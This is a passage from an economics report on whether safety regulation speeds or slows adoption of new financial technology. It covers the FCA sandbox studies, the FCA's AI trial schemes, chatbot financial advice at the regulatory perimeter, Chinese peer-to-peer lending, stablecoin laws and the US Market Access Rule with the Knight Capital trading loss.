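The 15 per cent figure is harder to interpret. If a firm becomes 50 per cent more likely to raise money and its deals stay the same size, the average amount it raises should also rise by 50 per cent. The mismatch probably comes from the scale. To keep the quarters in which firms raised nothing, the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the amount, so the result depends on the unit of currency. A firm that goes from nothing to $4.7 million, the average deal, counts as a rise of 1.7 if the data are in millions of dollars and 15.4 if they are in dollars. The researchers also tried methods designed for data with many zeros, and the effect stayed positive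 and significant. So there is decent evidence that funding rose, but exact comparisons with other programmes would be unreliable if they used the 15 per cent figure or the $700,000 per deal derived from it.

### Why would investors care about a trial?

Cornelli and colleagues think entry helped in two ways. One is that investors learned something about the firm from it. Most of the gain went to firms less than five years old, about which investors know little, and older firms gained hardly anything. After entry, the number of first-time investors in a deal rose by about 30 per cent or more, and a larger share came from the United States. An American fund knows less about a London start-up than a London fund does, so it should learn more from the FCA's acceptance.

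The timing also fits this explanation. Funding rose in the first quarter after entry, peaked in the third and returned to normal after about two years. If investors had been discovering good firms for themselves, the rise should have been more gradual.

The other explanation is that the case officer saved firms some of the work of understanding the rules. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less from entry, presumably because they needed less of this help. This evidence is indirect, and those chief executives may differ from others in more than their background.

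The researchers reject the idea that the sandbox helped firms only by publicising them, since publicity should have helped every kind of firm. But they concede in a footnote that publicity could do more for small, young firms that investors had not noticed. Their results don't clearly show whether investors were responding to the regulator's checks or just hearing of these firms for the first time.

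The FCA warns in its *Regulatory sandbox application guide* that it will not endorse a proposal or introduce a firm to investors. Investors may still treat acceptance into the sandbox as an endorsement. In 2018 interviews, participants told the consultancy Deloitte that acceptance had made them more credible to investors and customers.

### Evidence that other firms gained instead

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same five cohorts in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* and reached a different conclusion about the participants. They asked separately whether sandbox firms were better than similar firms, which they call screening, and whether sandbox firms did better after entry than before, which they call momentum.

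The researchers took start-ups that were no more than seven years old when they entered the sandbox and paired each with a high-growth company from the same industry and founding year. This left 38 pairs with fundraising data and 46 with company accounts. The sandbox firms were bigger, with an average of 22 employees against 11, and raised money in 17 per cent of quarters against 13 per cent. But the researchers found no significant momentum in fundraising. In the raw figures, the sandbox firms raised money more often before entry (20 per cent of quarters) than after it (16 per cent).

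The samples were so small that finding "no significant momentum" does not show there was no momentum. The central estimate is that employment rose by roughly 15 per cent after entry, but the standard error implies a range from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of more than three-quarters. With a range this wide, an effect as large as the one Cornelli and colleagues report would be easy to miss.

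Hellmann and colleagues did find gains among firms outside the sandbox. When a start-up entered the sandbox, more new companies appeared in its industry two and three quarters later, and more of the industry's existing start-ups raised money four quarters later. They suggest that firms copied solutions the regulator had already accepted. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a similar platform afterwards knew that the FCA would probably accept the same approach.

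One firm's compliance work could plausibly lower the cost for other firms in this way, but the statistical evidence is weaker. It rests on about 20 industries, and the researchers looked at dates from four quarters before entry to four quarters after, so one or two results could look significant by chance. A fashionable industry might also attract sandbox applicants first and other start-ups a few months later, without either causing the other.

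### How the same sandbox produced two answers

The studies probably disagree partly because they followed firms for different lengths of time. Hellmann and colleagues followed each firm for up to three years after entry, and for more than ten quarters on average. Cornelli and colleagues stopped in mid-2019, when their last cohort had only just entered and the one before it had been in for a year. Their data therefore give more weight to the months just after entry, when the effect they found was largest. When they left out the first four quarters, the remaining effect was no longer significant. A short burst of funding would be easier to detect in their study than in Hellmann and colleagues', which averages over a longer period.

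The firms in the study by Hellmann and colleagues were also raising money almost three times as often per quarter as those in the earlier study, so they may have needed the FCA's help less. Their comparison group was hard to outperform, because it came from a database that lists only companies that have already shown signs of high growth, such as an equity investment.

Hellmann and colleagues point out that Cornelli and colleagues, unlike them, let the effect of entry vary with a firm's characteristics, such as its age and whether it was based in London. The resulting estimate may describe one type of firm instead of the average firm. Cornelli and colleagues also compared each firm with its own past, which removes permanent differences between firms and makes a small effect easier to detect.

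If other firms in the industry did benefit, both studies may understate the sandbox's effect. For example, if funding rises by 20 per cent for sandbox firms and by 10 per cent for rivals that copy the approved design, a comparison between the two groups shows a gain of only about 10 per cent and leaves out the rivals' gain. Cornelli and colleagues had to assume that rivals did not benefit in this way.

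Based on these studies, start-ups probably get a burst of funding around the time they enter a supervised trial. Lasting growth is less certain, although the survival results in the 2024 paper are some evidence for it.

### Selection, and the firms nobody counts

Comparing early and late cohorts accounts for how the FCA selected firms, but not for when firms chose to apply. A founder will probably apply when the product is nearly ready, which is also a natural time to look for investors. Funding would then jump around the date of entry even if the sandbox had no effect. Cornelli and colleagues saw no unusual rise in funding before entry, but there would also be none if founders had waited until the product was ready to seek investment.

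Rejected applicants, especially those the panel only just turned down, would make a better comparison group because they also thought they were ready, but neither research team used them. The FCA accepted 166 of the 501 applications to the first seven cohorts, so there should be more than 300 unsuccessful applications to study.

The public list of participants is also incomplete, because the FCA adds a firm only once it starts testing. This may be why the regulator counts 131 acceptances in the first five cohorts while the researchers found 118 and 111 firms, although repeat entries could explain some of the gap. Any firm that won a place but ran out of money while waiting for its licence would be missing from the research, which would make the sandbox look more helpful than it was.

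The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that about 71 per cent of former participants were still active in September 2026. The figure has no comparison group, and participants have included banks that were never likely to close as well as start-ups that entered recently. The FCA is still examining whether the products that participants tested are in use, which would be a much better measure of adoption.

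### Do these results concern safety rules at all?

Firms outside the sandbox faced the same rules as those inside it, but usually without a case officer, a tailored route to a licence or the chance of a waiver. Studies of the sandbox therefore measure the effect of giving regulated firms this help. They don't show that regulation itself helps innovation, though people sometimes cite the sandbox as proof that it does.

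In the formula given at the start, the help lowers c, the compliance cost, while the limits on customers and the supervision may lower q, the chance of failure that investors or users perceive. Either change could raise funding, but only a lower q would be a trust effect from a safety requirement. The results for foreign and first-time investors are the best sign of such an effect. The finding about founders with legal training suggests that the help reduced a cost that regulation had created.

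A sandbox can also become a hurdle itself. Hester Peirce, a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned in 2018 that regulators running sandboxes might act as gatekeepers and slow innovation. Another worry is that the firms a regulator picks will have an unfair advantage over those it leaves out. Both objections are stronger when the FCA turns away nine in ten applicants than they were when it accepted a third.

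### Countries that courted fintech

Governments took very different approaches to fintech. Fenwick and colleagues divided twelve jurisdictions into "reactive" ones, which did little about fintech or regulated it piecemeal, and "proactive" ones, which consulted, gave guidance or ran sandboxes. They then compared growth in the number of fintech companies receiving their first venture capital between 2014 and 2016. Growth seemed to hold up better where regulators offered guidance or sandboxes.

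This evidence is weak because the study covers only twelve cases and does not adjust for the size of the economy, the supply of venture capital or anything else. A government may take an interest in fintech because the industry is already booming. The categories are also loose, since American agencies serve as examples of both approaches. The first British cohort entered the sandbox in November 2016, so almost none of the growth in the study could have come from a completed trial there.

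*Shopping for Convenience?* (Ojeda Plasencia, 2023), a master's thesis on European countries between 2013 and 2021, found no significant relationship between sandboxes and fintech funding in regressions that allow for fixed differences between countries. This doesn't refute the British results either, because a scheme that admits a couple of dozen firms at a time could help those firms considerably without visibly changing a country's total fintech funding.

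### The licence as a barrier and as a signal

A licence signals safety to investors when careful firms can get one more easily than careless firms. Suppose investors' trust is worth 5 to a start-up. If qualifying costs a careful firm 3 and a careless one 8, only careful firms apply, and investors can infer that a licensed firm is careful. If it costs both firms 3, both apply and investors learn nothing about safety. If it costs both firms 8, neither applies. A long queue has the same effect as a high cost for both, because careful firms have to wait too.

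The FCA recognises that full authorisation can be "too costly/difficult for a viable and short test", and its *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* include such cases. Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* (2018) reports that even among start-ups admitted to the sandbox, most of those surveyed had underestimated the time and resources they needed to prepare. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reports that most firms in the same survey found authorisation daunting, and it advised applicants to hire a legal and compliance team first.

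Refusals, as well as costs, may deter firms. City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance* reports that Britain's FCA approved 13 cryptoasset firm registrations in the year to April 2026, more than twice as many as in 2024, while rejections fell from nine to one in a year. Applications still fell from 27 to 22, and City AM suggests that the earlier rejections may have put firms off.

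That could be true, and if so, a regulator can keep a reputation for strictness after it becomes less strict. But a drop of five applications is small, and some firms may simply have decided to wait, because Britain was about to replace the scheme and would open applications for the new cryptoasset licence in September 2026. According to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*, the many payments and crypto firms that joined the sandbox in 2025 and 2026 mostly wanted clarity about the coming rules. They don't seem to have lost interest in Britain.

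### Trials for AI

The FCA now runs two schemes for AI. AI Live Testing helps firms work out how to manage and monitor a system as they put it into use. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms at an earlier stage data, computing power and software to build and test prototypes.

The FCA (2026) announced eight firms for the second round of AI Live Testing, including Barclays, UBS and the credit-data company Experian. The systems they are testing include ones for investment support, money-laundering checks and payments by AI agents. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, provides technical help. Testing began in April and should finish by the end of 2026. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether these firms deployed AI sooner or more safely than they would have alone.

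The Supercharged Sandbox has had far more applicants than places. The first round had 132 applications and ended up with 23 places. The second, which the FCA announced with Anthropic as a supplier of AI models, had 199 applications for 21 places. One participant in the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox Showcase (January 2026) video Transcript* (2026) had half expected to "get told, no, you can't do that", and valued the chance to find out before spending much time and money. That is a real benefit if it is common, but the FCA chose the speakers and the film, so this participant's experience may not be typical.

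The acceptance rates support firms' complaint to the UK government that places are scarce. Firms also said that smaller companies and new entrants found the schemes harder to navigate, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. In 2025, 87 per cent of the firms applying to the Regulatory Sandbox and a related advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, but well-known companies took more than half the places in the second round of AI Live Testing. Without a breakdown of applicants for that round, we cannot tell whether small firms were rejected or did not apply.

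More places in supervised trials would help, but a few dozen firms a year cannot account for much of an industry's use of AI. Any larger effect would have to come from other firms copying what worked, as Hellmann and colleagues think happened with earlier fintech products. The FCA keeps sandbox proposals confidential, so outsiders can copy only what participants launch or what the regulator publishes. Its planned reports on the AI trials could therefore do more for adoption than the trials themselves, if they specify which controls the FCA accepted and which it did not.

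## What happens when safety rules cover only some firms or arrive late?

A start-up whose app recommends investments needs a licence even for a trial, but a general-purpose chatbot that answers the same customer's question doesn't, as the FCA now reads the law. The regulatory perimeter separates the activities and firms that a regulator's rules cover from those they don't. A rule can slow a technology on one side of the perimeter and speed it up on the other, so a study of only one side can give a badly wrong estimate of the overall effect.

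Governments often leave a new technology alone for its first few years. People who favour early rules argue that adoption suffers later, once failures have destroyed customers' trust. They usually cite peer-to-peer lending in China and crypto-assets, but both are weaker evidence than they look.

### How customers cross the line

Suppose lenders make 1,000 home loans a year: banks make 700 and lightly regulated lenders make 300. A new rule makes bank loans more expensive, and banks cut back to 500. Of the 200 borrowers they lose, 120 go to the lightly regulated lenders and 80 do not borrow. The total falls by 8 per cent, to 920 loans, but the lightly regulated lenders grow by 40 per cent, and their share of the market rises from 30 to about 46 per cent. If they use newer technology than the banks, the rule has spread that technology while reducing total lending.

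Economists use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for this shift of business to wherever the rules are lighter. It can happen without anyone evading the rules, since the borrowers in the example just took the cheaper loan.

The shift also distorts the standard before-and-after comparison. Bank lending fell by 29 per cent while lending by the other companies rose by 40 per cent. A researcher who treated those companies as unaffected by the rule would estimate its effect at almost 70 percentage points, even though most of that gap comes from customers changing lender.

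### American mortgages after the financial crisis

The best-known study of this kind of shift is *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), by Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru. Shadow banks are lenders that take no deposits and so escape most bank regulation. Their share of new US home loans rose from roughly 30 per cent in 2007 to 50 per cent in 2015. By then about a quarter of their loans came from fintech lenders, which the study defines as lenders whose borrowers can complete nearly the whole application online.

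The study used federal records of mortgage applications and data on individual loans from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many US mortgages. It first compared counties. After the crisis, banks faced higher capital requirements, harsher treatment of the fees they earn for collecting mortgage payments, and lawsuits over old loans. Savings banks also moved to a new supervisor, the OCC, when Congress abolished their old one. These burdens fell more heavily on some banks, and therefore on some counties, than on others. Banks pulled back more in the counties where they were more constrained, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

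The researchers estimated the causes using a model in which banks compete with fintech lenders and with shadow banks that use ordinary technology. Ordinary shadow banks escape the bank rules but have no special software, so their gains over banks indicate the effect of regulation. Fintech lenders face much the same rules as other shadow banks, so their gains over those rivals indicate the effect of technology. The model attributes about 60 per cent of the growth in shadow banks' market share to regulation and about 30 per cent to technology.

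The 60 per cent estimate is less reliable than the county results. The model estimates the burden of regulation from lost bank business that prices and funding costs cannot explain. If a bank stopped mortgage lending because its directors became more cautious in 2008, the model would attribute that lost business to regulation.

The figures also don't show that regulation increased the total use of new technology, because they explain market share. Shadow banks replaced only part of the lending that banks gave up, and about three-quarters of shadow bank loans in 2015 came from lenders with ordinary technology, so many borrowers who left the banks probably adopted nothing new. Some borrowers did want online mortgages, though. Fintech borrowers paid 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more in interest, or around $300 a year on a $200,000 loan, apparently for convenience.

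In later work on the same market, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues modelled how lending changes when banks and shadow banks both adjust to a rule. In their model, changes in capital requirements mattered much less than disruptions to the market in which lenders sell their loans, such as a central bank's bulk purchases of bonds. When a costly rule covers only some lenders, the others may thus keep total lending from falling as much, but part of the risk the rule was meant to control moves to firms with lighter supervision.

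### Financial advice from chatbots

Britain now has a similar split between banks and chatbots that give financial advice. Say a woman asks whether to move £20,000 of savings into a particular share fund. If her bank's app recommends the fund based on her circumstances, the bank must check that it suits her and may have to compensate her if it did not. A chatbot can also take into account everything she has typed about her debts, age and plans, but she has no formal route to redress if its answer is bad. The UK government complains in its July 2026 plan that people turn to chatbots for everyday money questions but cannot get equivalent features from their own banks.

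*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board of how AI may change consumer finance, gives survey figures showing that one in five adults say they are open to letting AI make decisions for them, while only 9 per cent get regulated advice. Most people who ask a chatbot about money are therefore probably not leaving a human adviser, and much of this use is probably new.

More recent surveys suggest that many users misunderstand what protection they have when they use AI for investing. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) describes a July FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying them. About 80 per cent of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44 per cent of the younger respondents wrongly believed that the information it gave them was regulated.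 In an April survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40 per cent correctly said that they would have no formal recourse over investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Neither survey measured whether anyone lost money.

If people ask chatbots about investments partly because they mistakenly assume the answers are regulated, AI companies are benefiting from trust that regulated firms paid for. In October the FCA asked AI companies to put clear disclaimers on financial answers, though it set no deadline. It could test for this trust effect by checking whether people who see the disclaimers ask fewer questions about money. If they do, belief in protection was supporting adoption. If not, convenience probably explains more of it.

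### Should the line move outward, or the rules inside it loosen?

The argument for extending the rules to chatbots is that anyone who provides the same service should have the same duties. Mills also worries that AI companies may come to rely on referral fees or paid placement. An answer that looks neutral could then be a sales pitch from a company with none of a salesman's legal duties.

Some people think the law may already cover general-purpose AI tools that give financial advice. The FCA regulates activities, whoever carries them out. It currently thinks that a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably need permission, but that a general-purpose one does not. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026), a lawyer's opinion piece, disputes the exemption for general-purpose tools but accepts that there are "genuine legal complications".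 One complication, which Mills also raises, is how to test whether advice is given "by way of business" when the product has many other uses. *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* (Hughes, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords have pressed the FCA on whether to bring ChatGPT within its rules.

The main argument against extending the rules to AI companies is that they might respond by making their chatbots refuse questions about money. The developers would lose little, but people without an adviser would lose a source of help, and it isn't clear that a bad answer is worse for them than no answer. The UK government also points out that the same tools give medical, legal and tax advice. A developer that needed a separate licence for each kind of advice would face a high fixed cost for a product it often gives away.

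Another option is to loosen the rules for banks. A recent reform called targeted support already lets firms make recommendations to groups of customers who share certain characteristics. The bank can tell our saver what might suit people in her position, but the chatbot can still tailor its answer to her alone. Loosening the rules further would let banks compete, and their customers would keep some right to complain. But the duties exist largely because banks sell investments as well as recommend them.

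Under Britain's Designated Activities Regime, the Treasury can impose rules on one specific activity without requiring full authorisation. Mills wants the FCA to have such tools ready and to use them when there is evidence of harm, market distortion or firms exploiting the gap. That order seems sensible, since the dispute is largely about how good chatbot advice is compared with what people would otherwise do, and nobody has yet measured that. In its plan, the government asks the FCA for a review and the industry for voluntary wording that tells customers whether a service is regulated, but doesn't choose a side. In October an FCA board member, Jessica Rusu, acknowledged that the boundary was becoming blurred, as Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports.

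### Peer-to-peer lending in China

Chatbot advice is too new to show whether light regulation eventually hurts a technology. China's peer-to-peer lending industry, in which websites matched savers with borrowers without a bank in between, has already ended, so its full history is available to study.

China's government at first encouraged peer-to-peer lending platforms as a way to get credit to small borrowers, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021), and supervision was lax. By November 2015 more than 3,600 platforms were operating. Huang calculates in *Why Did the Peer-to-Peer Lending Market Fail in China?* that from 2013 to 2018 China's trading volume exceeded the rest of the world's combined. At the peak, Chinese peer-to-peer lending was ten times the American total, or about two and a half times as much per person.

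Around the start of 2016, Ezubao, one of the largest platforms, turned out to be a fraud that had taken some 50 billion yuan from about 900,000 people. Officials began a crackdown that year, and more than 2,000 platforms failed between early 2016 and late 2019 (Caixin Global's *In Depth*, 2019). Outstanding loans nevertheless kept growing until late 2017, when they peaked at about 1.3 trillion yuan, and they were still at that level in June 2018.

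After that the market shrank every month. Han's *China's Scandal-Ridden P2P Sector Continues Shrinking* (2019) reports that by November 2019 there were 456 platforms with 541 billion yuan in outstanding loans, almost 60 per cent less than seventeen months earlier. Caixin Global's *Charts of the Day* (2019) shows that new lending in September 2019 was 69.7 billion yuan, the least since early 2015. Caixin Global's *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020) reports that three platforms were left at the start of November 2020, and Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020) reports that there were none by the middle of the month. At its height the sector had 50 million investors. In August 2020 the chief banking regulator said that they were still owed more than 800 billion yuan. The police had recovered about a tenth of that by early 2021.

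### The American platforms

The United States regulated the same business early. Its two main platforms, Prosper and Lending Club, started in 2005 and 2006. Savers bought notes whose return depended on a borrower's repayments, and such notes count as securities under laws from the 1930s. In 2008 both platforms stopped taking new investors for months while they registered.

The platforms then needed approval from individual states. Twenty-two states apply a "merit review", in which the regulator must find that the scheme would not defraud investors (Cumming, Farag and colleagues, 2026, *How Disruptive is Financial Technology?*). A platform failed the review if it could not verify borrowers' stated income and jobs, and nobody in that state could then invest through it. Most other states required only disclosure, though seven allowed only "sophisticated" investors to buy the notes.

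Safety requirements in the merit-review states slowed adoption directly, by forbidding it until the platform improved its checks. Savers elsewhere in the country could already take part. Cumming and colleagues found that when a state allowed the platforms in, small banks there raised the interest rate they paid on deposits by about 5.9 per cent, for example from 1 per cent to roughly 1.06 per cent. They compared branches of the same bank in different states in the same quarter, which rules out most other causes. Small banks evidently thought their depositors might leave, which suggests that the restrictions had been holding back real demand. The study doesn't measure how many savers used the platforms.

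The American market stayed much smaller than China's and lasted longer. Early regulation spared Americans losses on the scale of China's, but it did not secure a lasting place for the original idea of ordinary people lending to one another. Lending Club stopped selling notes to individual savers at the end of 2020, weeks after the last Chinese platform closed, as it prepared to buy a bank.

### What killed the Chinese platforms?

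Huang says investors gradually lost confidence as collapses and frauds mounted. *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms* (He and Li, 2020) offers some support. Its model of platform survival treats bankruptcy and owners running off with the money as separate outcomes. Both were less likely at large platforms, those with listed companies as big shareholders, and those that disclosed more. Investors may have stayed with the platforms they could check, or well-run platforms may disclose more and fail less regardless of what investors think.

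Lending kept rising for about two years after Ezubao's very public collapse, even as hundreds of other platforms were failing. This doesn't fit the trust explanation well, because if failures frighten investors away, lending should have stalled in 2016. Savers may have moved to bigger platforms that they believed were safe, which would delay the effect, but allowing for such a delay could make the theory fit a stall at almost any date.

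The business cycle is another possible cause of the crisis. McKinsey's *What today's shake-out in China's peer-to-peer lending market means for fintech* says that credit tightened and the economy softened, especially in property, which made business borrowers more likely to default just as investors were rushing to withdraw. McKinsey expected a few dominant companies to emerge. None did, though they probably would have in an ordinary shake-out.

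None did, because the government closed the market, so the final zero doesn't show how many people still wanted to lend this way. Official pressure also affected the earlier decline, and politics influenced when platforms failed. He and Li found that owners of failing platforms were much less likely to run off just before major political events. A saver who withdrew money in 2019 might have feared fraud, or might have feared that the police would shut the platform first, and the published totals cannot distinguish these motives.

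In China, weak rules allowed enormous losses, the losses provoked a crackdown, and the crackdown ended adoption. Weak early rules can therefore hurt a technology even if its customers never lose confidence in it, and careful platforms fail along with careless ones. The case supports only this claim, which is narrower than the one people usually draw from it.

### Crypto-assets after the failures of 2022

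Crypto-assets had failures on a similar scale, but no major Western government shut the market down. In May 2022 TerraUSD, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar), collapsed. TerraUSD and its sister token had together been worth about $40 billion. That November the exchange FTX went bankrupt with roughly $8 billion of customers' money missing.

Laws for stablecoins followed. The stablecoin provisions of the European Union's law have applied since June 2024 and require issuers to be authorised, to hold reserves and to redeem tokens at face value on demand. In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers to back each token fully with cash or similarly safe assets. The table gives rounded worldwide totals from DefiLlama, a website that tracks crypto-assets.

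| Date | Event | Stablecoins in issue |
|---|---|---|
| Early May 2022 | Eve of TerraUSD's collapse | $190bn |
| November 2022 | FTX fails | $145bn |
| June 2023 | EU law enters into force | $130bn |
| Autumn 2023 | Lowest point | $125bn |
| June 2024 | EU stablecoin rules start to apply | $160bn |
| July 2025 | US law signed | $260bn |
| October 2025 | Three months later | $300bn |

The amount of stablecoins in circulation is a rough measure of adoption, since a token may sit untouched in an account. If protection speeds adoption by building trust, users should leave after failures and return once they are protected. The amount in circulation fell by about a third after the failures, but it began to recover in autumn 2023, more than half a year before the EU's stablecoin rules applied and nearly two years before the American law. This suggests that the failures' effect was temporary and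 that something other than the rules reversed it. Rising crypto prices are an obvious candidate, because traders use stablecoins to move in and out of other tokens.

Growth sped up after the American law, from around $8 billion a month over the previous year to around $15 billion a month. But most of the law's duties did not bind issuers immediately and could take effect as late as January 2027. Any effect in 2025 came from the expectation of rules or from the signal that the government would tolerate the product. Firms might value that signal even if the law made nothing safer, so the faster growth does not clearly show that the law increased trust.

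Comparing individual coins supports the trust explanation a little more. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, did not seek authorisation in the EU, and exchanges had withdrawn its main token from European customers by the end of March 2025. Its rival Circle obtained a licence. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the value of Circle's dollar token roughly doubled to more than $60 billion, while Tether's grew by a little under half to about $160 billion. But Tether's token added more in dollars, almost all of it outside the EU's reach. Circle was also recovering from March 2023, when part of its reserves was stuck in a failing American bank. Many holders left Circle then, while Tether grew despite disclosing less about its reserves.

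Households behaved more as the trust story predicts. In the Federal Reserve's yearly survey of household finances, the share of US adults who had held or used crypto-assets fell from 12 per cent in 2021 to 10 per cent in 2022 and 7 per cent in 2023, and was only 8 per cent in 2024. The 2022 responses were collected just before FTX failed. Falling prices could explain the decline, but household use barely rose when prices recovered strongly in 2024. A failure may keep cautious savers away for years without deterring professional traders. If so, totals measured in dollars will hide the loss of many small users, because a few large ones can replace them.

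## Did mandatory checks on orders slow algorithmic trading?

Stock exchanges record the time of every order to a tiny fraction of a second, so trading provides better evidence on safety requirements than lending or crypto-assets do. An American requirement that brokers check orders before they reach the market also took effect on a known day. It concerned algorithmic trading, in which software decides the timing, price or size of orders. The checks slowed traders whose profits depended on speed and probably drove some of them out, yet trading became slightly cheaper for other investors.

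### How an automated order reaches the exchange

Suppose a fund's software generates an order to buy 500 shares. Only members of an exchange can trade on it directly, so the fund's computer sends the order to a broker. The broker's computer checks the order and sends it to the exchange under the broker's identification code. The exchange's matching engine, a program that pairs buyers with sellers, then either executes the order immediately or adds it to the list of waiting orders.

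Sending an order through the broker adds a delay, which an estimate in WatersTechnology's *Aite* put at 4 to 8 milliseconds on a typical connection of this kind. A rival program could act several times in that interval. Some brokers therefore let fast customers use the broker's code and send orders straight to the exchange without any checks. Traders called this "naked" or "unfiltered" access. If a customer's program went wrong, it could run up losses larger than the customer could pay before anyone at the broker knew.

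### What the Market Access Rule requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended naked access with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010. The rule makes the broker responsible for applying the checks before each trade, even when the customer is a hedge fund or another broker, according to *Market Access* by FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. JD Supra reports a few limited exceptions. The rule also covers trades a broker makes with its own money.

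*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an SEC enforcement order against a broker that broke the rule, lists the required checks. A broker's systems must block orders that look like mistakes because their price or size is out of range or they duplicate earlier orders. They must also block any order that would take a customer over a pre-set credit limit or the broker over a limit on its capital. Other controls must keep orders within the exchanges' and regulators' rules. The broker must document these controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

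The credit check is probably the hardest to do quickly. A computer can tell whether a price is absurd from just the order and the current market price. But the credit check requires an up-to-date total of everything the customer has outstanding, which the broker has to consult and update with every order. Without that total, the broker wouldn't know to refuse a $300,000 purchase by a customer who has already used $9.8 million of a $10 million limit.

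Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011, but brokers had until 30 November to put the credit and capital checks in place. On that day Adam Afshar, who ran a trading firm that used AI, complained that the rule could create a "two-tier market" in which brokers traded fast and their customers traded more slowly (Flanagan 2011, *Market Access Rule Debated*). Afshar had an obvious interest, but his prediction was reasonable.

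### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different markets.

SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending small orders once the customer's full order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

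In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

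At about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system began sending staff emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, orders with the reused setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept buying and selling for customers whose orders it had already filled. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

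In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

Knight checked orders on their way into SMARS but didn't compare them with the orders that came out. The unexplained shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Senior staff could see the account growing on a monitoring screen, which showed trades after they had happened, ran late on busy days and did not display the limits. A working version of the capital check that became compulsory on 30 November 2011 would have cut the router off early.

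Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied it. The department mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if the router itself failed. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks generated live prices from test data, and it responded with changes to prevent that particular mistake.

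Knight was a large, experienced broker that believed it was complying a year after the rule began, though it settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and a missing check is easier to identify after an accident than before one. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had lost 38 times as much from the accident itself. If the prospect of such a loss did not make Knight check its router, a $12 million fine was unlikely to. In *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, the lawyers Bashur and Eckert (2021) put total fines over the rule's first ten years at about $80 million and complained that brokers had to piece together what the rule meant from enforcement cases.

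Knight's mistake also cost other investors money. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10 per cent and Knight accounted for more than half the trading. Investors who bought a stock while Knight was pushing it up paid too much, while those who sold it gained.

### How a delay can make trading cheaper

A market maker is a firm that continually offers to both buy and sell a share, and earns the difference between the two prices. Its main risk is adverse selection, where the people most eager to accept its offer are those who know the price is wrong.

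Say a share is worth $100. A market maker offers to buy at $99.95 and to sell at $100.05, so it expects to make 5 cents on each trade with an ordinary investor. Then good news raises the share's value to $100.20. The market maker's software tries to withdraw the offer to sell at $100.05, but a faster trader accepts it first. The market maker has sold a share worth $100.20 for $100.05, and loses 15 cents.

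If the market maker does 60 ordinary trades and faster traders take its outdated offer 20 times, it earns 60 × 5 = 300 cents and loses 20 × 15 = 300 cents. It breaks even, so it cannot offer investors a better price. Suppose a check delays the fast traders slightly, and the market maker withdraws its offer in time on 5 of those 20 occasions. Competition can then push its margin down to 4 cents, where it still breaks even, earning 60 × 4 = 240 cents and losing 15 × 16 = 240 cents. An ordinary investor saves a cent a share, and the number of trades falls from 80 to 75. More generally, the break-even margin is mJ / (n + m), where n is the number of ordinary trades, m is the number of trades in which the market maker is too slow, and J is the price jump.

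This works only if the check delays the fast traders more than it delays the market maker. The rule applies to both, but this is plausible because a market maker protects itself by cancelling an order. A cancellation uses no credit, so the broker has little to check.

### What changed on 30 November 2011

The best study of the rule, *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021), examined the introduction of the credit and capital checks in US share trading. It concluded that the checks delayed orders and forced out some strategies that depended on speed, and that market makers then had more time to correct their prices. Liquidity, meaning how cheaply and quickly investors can trade, improved.

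Their *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"* gives the detailed results. The sample has 40 large, 40 medium and 40 small stocks, with daily figures from October 2011 to January 2012. The researchers compared each stock before and after 30 November, allowing for its price, volatility, how heavily investors traded it and any steady trend. The first three measures in the table are percentages of the share price.

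| Measure | Average over the period | Change after 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a trade to the investor | 0.067 | −0.004 |
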